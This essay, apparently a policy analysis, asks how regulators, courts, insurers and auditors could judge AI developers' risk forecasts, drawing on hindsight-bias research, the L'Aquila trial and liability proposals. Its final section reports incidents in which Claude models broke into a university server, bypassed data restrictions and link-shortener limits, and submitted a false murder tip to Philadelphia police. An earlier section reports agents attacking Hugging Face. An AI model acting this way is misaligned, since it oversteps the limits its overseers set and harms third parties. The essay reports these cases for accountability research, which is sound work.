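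Even professional judges show hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan with 84 German judges, most of them early in their careers. Judges who knew what harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence, than judges who read the same case without the outcome.

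### What reduces hindsight bias?

The most promising remedy for hindsight bias is to tell people how likely the harm was before it happened. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one scenario, a farmer who houses fruit pickers beside a river spends money on new kitchens instead of flood protection. People who read that a flood then killed a worker and two children thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than people who read that the river stayed low.

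Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies. Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome helped somewhat, and so did asking them to think about other possible outcomes. Having an expert state the original probability worked best, but for a new kind of AI agent there may be no expert who knows the probability. A's 2% can't replace an expert's estimate, because A has an interest in a low figure. Independent experts would have to give estimates before release, so that the forum would have a figure that came from neither the developer nor hindsight.

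A prediction record also helps by showing what the developer believed and why. Fischhoff cites a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. A written record prevents this mistake, but its readers may still be biased. Once a customer has lost money, the tester who wrote 5% in A's record will look prescient, even though the loss hardly shows whether 5% was a better estimate than 2%.

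Some evidence suggests that records alone don't prevent hindsight bias. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) studied 351 researchers who presented posters at conferences, some of whom had preregistered their studies by recording their plans before seeing the results. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, preregistration had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how expected the results seemed to the researchers afterwards. The researchers were describing their own work, so the study is weak evidence of how a regulator would judge someone else's.

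A forum could learn more from a record by reading it without knowing the outcome. This is difficult for courts, because trials usually happen only after some harm. A regulator could instead collect the records of 50 products, some of which had caused harm, and have reviewers grade them all before learning which. Comparing cases may also help. Kneer and Skoczeń note that when people see two equally careful drivers side by side, only one of whom kills a child, the vast majority judge them the same.

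If reviewers already know the outcome, the forum could ask them for two probabilities, one with hindsight and one as things looked before the outcome. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found that people who had first answered with hindsight lowered their average estimate from about 59% to 49% when asked for the earlier view. This result is more encouraging than that of Fischhoff's second experiment, perhaps because giving both answers makes people notice the difference.

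A forum can still consider the outcome, since even a single loss is some evidence about the risk, though weak. Reviewers could first grade the record without knowing what happened, then learn the outcome and explain any change to the grade, which would at least make an unjustified change visible. Penalties would need separate care, because Kneer and Skoczeń found that differences in perceived risk and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on how much punishment people wanted.

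### The L'Aquila trial

People who worry that forecasters will be punished for honest mistakes often cite the earthquake that killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. In October 2012, a court sentenced six scientists and engineers and one government official to six years in prison. Many newspapers reported that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. If that was the reason for the convictions, an AI developer's staff would be foolish to write down any forecast.

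Small tremors had shaken the area around L'Aquila for months, and on 31 March the seven men attended a meeting of experts in the city to discuss them. The prosecutors charged all seven with manslaughter and negligent injury. They accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes, but argued that the men had assessed the danger superficially and given the public incomplete and contradictory information, and that this had led some people to stay indoors.

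The official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, then deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, made the most damaging statement. In a television interview before the meeting, he said the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject the idea that a series of small tremors makes a large earthquake less likely. At the meeting, the scientists considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule it out. Some families in the area traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives of the dead testified that the reassurances had persuaded victims to stay inside.

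The trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven in connection with 29 of the deaths. He explained that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but that the defendants had failed to analyse and communicate the risk properly. In November 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and engineers. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction because of his reassurances to the public, but reduced his sentence to two years and suspended it. Italy's highest court confirmed these decisions in November 2015.

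The final result distinguishes an honest forecast from false reassurance. By the same reasoning, A's staff would have nothing to fear from writing 2% if they had searched well and explained the figure, even if a customer later lost money. A manager who read the figure and told customers fraud was impossible would be in a much worse position.

The case still gives forecasters reason to worry. The six scientists and engineers spent two years under a prison sentence before the appeals court cleared them, and waited another year for the acquittal to become final. Fear of such a trial could lead an AI company's staff to give every danger a 30% probability, which would protect them but help nobody decide what to fix. A fair system would have to protect honest, reasoned forecasts, even when they turn out to be wrong, and punish only people who hide what they know, invent figures or don't look for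 dangers.

### Small firms and overlooked groups

A duty that costs every company the same amount favours large ones. Suppose a proper search and record cost $60,000 for each release. That is 6% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $1 million, and 0.0006% for one that earns $10 billion. Strict rules could drive companies like B out of business and leave the market to the few developers that already dominate it.

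The usual answer is to scale the duty to foresee harm to the company. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit each system's risks, autonomy and context, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes. The duty to foresee harm could depend on what the system can do, how many people it reaches and what the company can afford.

A system's abilities and its reach should affect different parts of the developer's duty. Its abilities determine which harms the developer must look for, so a developer with six employees must still look for fraud if its agent can move money. Its reach determines how rare a harm can be and still be worth looking for. A failure that affects one user in a million will probably never affect any of B's 500 customers, but it would affect about 100 people if the product had 100 million users.

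A company's resources should count for less, because a customer who loses her savings is no better off if the company was small. B might reasonably keep a shorter record and rely on tests by the company that trained its underlying model. But if B can't afford the search that an agent with full access to bank accounts requires, it could sell an agent that can pay no more than $200 at a time. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a small laboratory that publishes a powerful model's weights may earn almost nothing and still reach millions of people.

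Scaling the duty by reach could be unfair to small groups of users, whose problems are easy to miss. Suppose 1% of users rely on software that reads the screen aloud, and an agent fails for a fifth of them. If the developer tests the agent with 300 randomly chosen users, about three will belong to this group, and there is a 51% chance that the agent will work for all three and the test will miss the problem. If the developer also recruits 30 users from this group, the chance of missing it falls to about one in 800. For a product with 100 million users, those extra 30 testers could reveal a failure that affects 200,000 people.

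A developer can't recruit 30 people from every possible group, so it has to find out which groups to include. The story-writing studies by Kieslich and colleagues suggest asking a varied set of people, since news consumers, content creators and technologists worried about different harms. A forum has a similar problem after release. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that people can challenge what an agent did only if somebody recognises their right to complain and they have the resources to do so. If they can't, the forum may never hear of the failure, and the developer's foresight will look better than it was.

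### Answering without taking the blame

A developer may search well for risks, make a sensible forecast and still cause serious harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* addresses cases like this with the idea of strict moral answerability, which means that a person can owe an explanation for a harm without being at fault. The idea comes from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the paper. In *AI and Responsibility*, he says that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

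Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver can't dismiss the accident as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. The child's parents have a right to ask what happened and what care he took, and he owes them an answer. He may only need to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

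Kiener builds on an argument by the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today but can't, the reason doesn't disappear. He now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver can no longer protect the child, so he has reason to do the next best thing, which includes explaining himself to the parents. Refusing would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver, not as a proof.

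The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a careful driver has no bad judgement to correct. If the driver couldn't have foreseen the accident, he also had no opportunity to act on the reasons against it. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions against accidents in general. This reply is convincing for familiar kinds of harm, such as collisions and fraud, but not for a kind nobody could have imagined, because nobody could have taken precautions against it. Strict answerability therefore has much the same limit as Lazar's horizon.

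The 2026 paper applies the idea to a woman whose AI agent handles her correspondence. If the agent exposes a confidential document in a way nobody could have expected, she still owes the people affected an answer. She may justify her instructions by showing that nothing was wrong with them, or she may admit a flaw but offer an excuse, such as that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. If the fault lies in how the agent follows instructions, the company that supplied it also owes an answer, but this doesn't reduce what she owes.

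If a customer lost money, A could show them its risk model, the results of its attacks and its reasons for choosing 2%. B could say only that it hadn't looked, which is neither a justification nor an excuse.

This answers only part of the objection. It shows that a forum can fairly demand an explanation even when a developer did nothing wrong, but the objection was mainly about blame and punishment. On that point Kiener largely agrees with the critics, since he thinks people can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care. Accountability as Bovens defines it also includes possible consequences. A forum would still have to find fault with the developer's search, its forecast or what it did with the forecast before imposing a fine. Having to answer also carries a risk for a company, because lawyers may use what it says in a later lawsuit.

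Kiener's condition also applies only after somebody has caused harm, so it gives nobody a right to question B in a year without fraud. He doesn't claim that it is the only ground for answerability. B's duty to guard against fraud could justify earlier questions, but that needs a separate argument. The 2026 paper also concerns a single person who supervises AI agents, and by its own account it would need further work to cover institutions. Unlike the lorry driver, a company may have to answer for a forecast after the employees who made it have left, and it can then give their reasons only if somebody wrote them down.

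## Who would judge a developer's foresight, and what would follow?

A developer is accountable for a forecast only if someone outside the team that wrote it can read it, question it and act on the answers. A regulator, an independent auditor, an insurer, a court, or the company's own board and shareholders could do this, but each lacks something the job requires.

### The possible judges

| Judge | Access to evidence | Expertise | Independence | Timing |
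|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand records if the law allows it | Usually less than the developer's | Good, apart from political pressure | Before or after harm |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show | High | Weak if the developer controls access or pay | Before or after harm |
| Insurer | Can refuse cover without documents | Good for common losses, poor for new ones | Good, up to the policy limit | Before cover starts and at each renewal |
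| Court | Can order both sides to hand over files | Comes from expert witnesses | Strong | After an injury, often years later |
| Board | Everything inside the company | Varies | Weak | At any time |
| Shareholders | Mostly public documents | Usually low | Weak, since they profit from releases | Mostly after bad news |

Courts have strong powers but act late, when hindsight already affects how people read a forecast. They also depend on experts, and Ramakrishnan expects injured people to have trouble finding witnesses who understand frontier models and will testify against the companies that build them. He would therefore let a plaintiff reach the jury without an expert if a model malfunctioned in an obvious way, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself. The jury could find the developer careless from the malfunction alone. A developer would then have more reason to bring its own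 records to court, since proof that it searched competently for risks might be its best defense.

An insurer loses its own money when it relies on a forecast that is too low. If it covered Developer B against a $5 million fraud and accepted an estimate of 2% when the true chance was 10%, it would charge about $100,000 a year for a risk with an expected cost of $500,000 a year. But an insurer that pays out at most $10 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would do $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage. It also has no past claims to help it price a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan cites a forthcoming article by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that draws on experience with cybersecurity to examine the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

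A's board could ask the tester why she wrote 5% when her colleagues wrote 2%. No outsider could do that so easily. But the directors also want the product to sell, and the shareholders who might restrain them see little more than the public does.

That leaves the regulator as the best candidate to make the decisions, if it can hire people who understand the records. The closest existing body in Washington is the Super Intelligence Force. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes it as a new government unit that President Trump has told to oversee AI development and safety. In October 2026 the administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (AFP, 2026) quotes the unit's leaders as calling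 this process "not optional". The requirement covers what a company does after an incident, but not what it expected beforehand. A White House unit is also more exposed to politics than an agency with its own statute.

### Auditors who need the developer's permission

A regulator that lacks expertise would probably hire outside evaluators, and Ramakrishnan doubts that they are independent enough. Former employees of the frontier companies founded many of the leading testing organisations and make up much of their staff. METR, for example, employs several people who used to work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many such experts still hold shares or options in their old firms and have friends there. The organisations also depend on developers for access to new models, so an evaluator that wrote a harsh report could lose access to the next one.

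Ramakrishnan quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who says that academics can turn down a company's money but still can't choose a truly independent direction. In his view, their success depends on acceptance by a research community whose agenda the companies set.

Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and doesn't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. Some recent evidence points the other way. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. OpenAI is unlikely to have welcomed these findings.

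A company can also check its records more carefully when it expects an outsider to read them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there.

Under the terms of that investigation, METR still depends on Anthropic. METR gets wide access, and Anthropic's employees may tell it confidential information, but the agreement runs for eight weeks and continues only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but METR can't insist on it.

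A legislature could give evaluators a right of access, let the regulator choose them, and fund their work with a levy on all developers. It could also make evaluators sell their shares in any company they assess. But excluding everyone who has ever worked at a frontier developer would be a mistake, because few of the people left could interpret the test logs.

### Making ignorance expensive

The mildest consequence of a poor forecast is a second round of questions. A regulator could also order a new search, delay a release, or fine a company that hadn't searched at all. Ramakrishnan considers what legislatures could do through liability law instead, and lists four options:

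- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages, beyond the victim's losses, if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm. In a milder version, it would pay them only if it had not made reasonable efforts to do so.
- A developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not employed competent and credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically.
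- After certain catastrophes, the officers and directors of a company that had not employed such outsiders would have to pay compensation themselves.
- After certain catastrophes, the company would face penalties or extra damages, and its officers and directors personal liability, if it had left out a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used. The omission would have to be a plausible cause of the disaster.

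Extra damages could give B a financial reason to investigate. Suppose a court would triple the $5 million if B had not investigated. At a 10% risk, B's expected liability would rise from $500,000 a year to $1.5 million, so a reasonable search would reduce it by $1 million a year even if the search found nothing. But if B has only $2 million, a $15 million judgment costs it no more than a $5 million one. Making directors personally liable would let courts collect from people who stay solvent when the company fails, though no director could pay for a catastrophe either.

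A rule that penalizes developers only for omitting precautions their rivals take would spare courts some argument about what was reasonable, since a comparable developer would already be taking the precaution. It would also give developers a reason to wait for one another to act first. A developer could not be penalized for failing to test long conversations for signs of user dependence, for example, if none of its rivals ran that test.

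Ramakrishnan thinks these options deserve study but doubts that any of them would be enough. They leave developers exposed to liability, so developers still have a reason not to investigate. This problem matters most at the frontier, where the harms that most need investigation could be large enough to bankrupt the developer. He therefore calls for independent checks before any harm occurs.

The options also require provable harm, and two of them require a successful lawsuit. Victims may prefer not to sue. According to Slabe, Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage, a choice he considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

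### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a criminal offence for companies. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using a system internally would count as deployment. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the system knew or intended. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

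His model is a British law of 2023. Under that law, a large organisation commits an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The organisation carries the burden of proof because it has the evidence.

Slabe wants a criminal law because damages, in his view, only move money between two parties. A conviction publicly condemns the company, and a court could then order it to withdraw a model or build a compliance programme under supervision. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, much as the law treats an employee's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. He rejects strict criminal liability for a similar reason, since convicting a company that had done everything right would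 weaken the condemnation a conviction carries.

Foresight would matter mainly to the defence. A company can hardly show that its precautions were reasonable without saying which dangers it looked for. A could bring its risk model and test results to court, but B would have no such evidence. B's lack of records would therefore weaken its own defence, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it would make the victim's claim harder to prove.

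But the offence still depends on harm, so B would be safe in a lucky year. Slabe is too optimistic in writing that a responsible company would have little to worry about. The L'Aquila scientists spent two years under a prison sentence before an appeals court acquitted them, and a company on trial could lose customers long before it won. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the threat of prosecution will change how the industry behaves.

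### Protecting honest forecasts

Each of these penalties makes it riskier to write down an honest forecast. A law that requires prediction records has to protect the people who write them truthfully.

One protection is confidential filing, in which the developer gives the regulator the full record and publishes only a summary. Ramakrishnan's disclosure option could allow this, since a report to the government alone would count. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's reading of the record, so the regulator should at least publish its own assessment.

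A plaintiff's lawyer could still demand the record, so legislators would also need to limit how courts can use it. American law already has such a limit for air accidents. Plaintiffs suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a crash as evidence, although they can use facts its investigators collected. A similar rule could keep a developer's probabilities and its staff's written objections out of private lawsuits while leaving the test results available. A's customer could then prove that hidden instructions had fooled the agent in half of the tests, but could not quote the tester who gave a probability of 5%.

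This protection would hurt victims of reckless companies. If a developer wrote "30% chance of serious fraud" and released its agent without safeguards, that entry would be a defrauded customer's best evidence for punitive damages, but she couldn't use it, so the regulator would have to punish the recklessness. A company that falsified its record or hid it from the regulator should lose the protection.

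American securities law offers a third model, a safe harbour, which shields anyone who meets certain conditions from liability. Congress created it in 1995 to reduce frivolous lawsuits by investors. It applies to forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts, by companies that already file regular reports. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* extends it to people acting for those companies and to outside reviewers they hire. FindLaw's *Finding the Harbor* notes that the safe harbour doesn't cover statements made when a company first sells shares to the public.

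The law firm Pillsbury explains that a company needs to meet only one of three conditions:

- it accompanied the forecast with meaningful warnings about important factors that could make the result materially different;
- the forecast was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect investors' decisions;
- the plaintiff cannot prove that the company actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

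Critics complain that the condition about warnings rewards boilerplate, because a company can attach the same long list of dangers to anything it says. According to FindLaw, the law's legislative history rules this out and requires substantive warnings. But because meeting one condition is enough for protection, a company that knows its forecast is false may still be safe if it warns well. Das (2011) argues in *A License to Lie* that the law does not protect such a company. A post on LexBlog disagrees and accuses courts of reading "or" as "and" when they hold that a company cannot give a meaningful warning if it knows its forecast is false.

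A company can also escape liability even if its warning is poor. American Express predicted in 2001 that its losses on high-yield debt would be substantially lower for the rest of the year. Pillsbury (2010) reports that a federal appeals court found the company's warnings inadequate. Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, explains that the company knew of a major, specific risk from rising defaults and didn't mention it. But the investors lost because they failed to show that American Express knew its forecast was misleading.

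Copying this condition directly into AI law would protect Developer B. B never looked for fraud, so no customer could prove that B knew its forecast was wrong. A safe harbour for AI developers would have to require a competent search as well as an honest belief. The developer should also have to name the specific assumption most likely to be wrong, and should have to meet all the conditions, not just one.

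Even then, the safe harbour would protect developers only from lawsuits over forecasts that were too optimistic, the kind investors usually bring. AI developers also fear that a victim will use a pessimistic forecast to prove that the developer knew of the risk. Only limits on the use of records in court would address that danger.

### Claude and the Philadelphia police

Incidents at Anthropic give some idea of how this would work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits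 During Internal Tests* adds that the server belonged to a university, and that the model broke in to finish a calculation after the university's public tool returned an error.

The best-documented case began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

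A judge of foresight would first ask what Anthropic had expected. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". So someone had considered what a model might do on live websites but had overlooked the risk of ordinary form submissions. Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. If that evaluation came first, some people at Anthropic already knew about the danger.

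The AI Incident Database lists another warning, an April report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had posted details of a security exploit to public websites during a test. After Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July, an expert named Gan told Associated Press reporter Chan that nobody should be surprised when an AI system with a goal and a free choice of methods does something out of bounds, but that is easier to say afterwards. A fairer test would be to give Claude's July instructions and a hundred random web pages to reviewers who haven't heard of the case, and ask them what could go wrong. If most reviewers mention false information in a form, Anthropic should have thought of it too.

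Anthropic's conduct after the tip is harder to excuse. On 23 July it began reviewing transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. But CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic stopped the process that had sent the tip only on 28 September, 67 days later. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that the review at first focused on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and later expanded to tests that used real websites.

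The safeguards in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, had a similar focus. They blocked models that tried to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gained internet access, whereas Haiku 4.5 had been given access deliberately. Anthropic seems to have learned quickly that a model might reach the internet by accident, but to have taken longer to recognize that a model allowed online might misbehave there. In September Anthropic warned that its tests probably had further gaps, which was correct but too general to help anyone foresee the incident involving a police tip form.

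| Question for Anthropic | What is public | Consequence it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone consider false submissions through real forms? | The instructions banned other actions but not this one | If nobody did, an order to search every test that uses live websites; if managers dismissed a warning, a fine |
| How likely and how serious did staff think such an act was? | Anthropic called the impact minimal, after the event | A duty to file estimates before the next live test |
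| Why did this process continue after 23 July? | The review began with cybersecurity tests | A fine, unless Anthropic had a good reason to think the process safe |
| Why did it take 72 days to find the tip? | Anthropic widened its review in stages | A deadline for checking transcripts of live tests |
| Did Anthropic tell the people affected? | It told the police nine days after finding the tip | A smaller penalty |
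| Will the new safeguards work? | They blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them | Independent tests on cases the safeguards' designers haven't seen |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, and a judge should press hardest on that. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

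Liability would achieve very little here. The police lost no money, so there is almost nothing to compensate, and extra damages would require somebody to win a lawsuit first. The tip was not a catastrophe, so directors would owe nothing, and it would fall below any threshold that Slabe's offence is likely to have. Only a regulator that can act without waiting for serious harm could impose the consequences in the table.

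The regulator would have to be careful, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own report. A safe harbour for forecasts wouldn't cover that report, which describes past events. If the regulator fined Anthropic as heavily as a company that had hidden the same facts, the next developer might decide not to search its transcripts. So disclosure has to reduce the fine substantially. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police already had the tip in their records but knew nothing about the incident until Anthropic told them.
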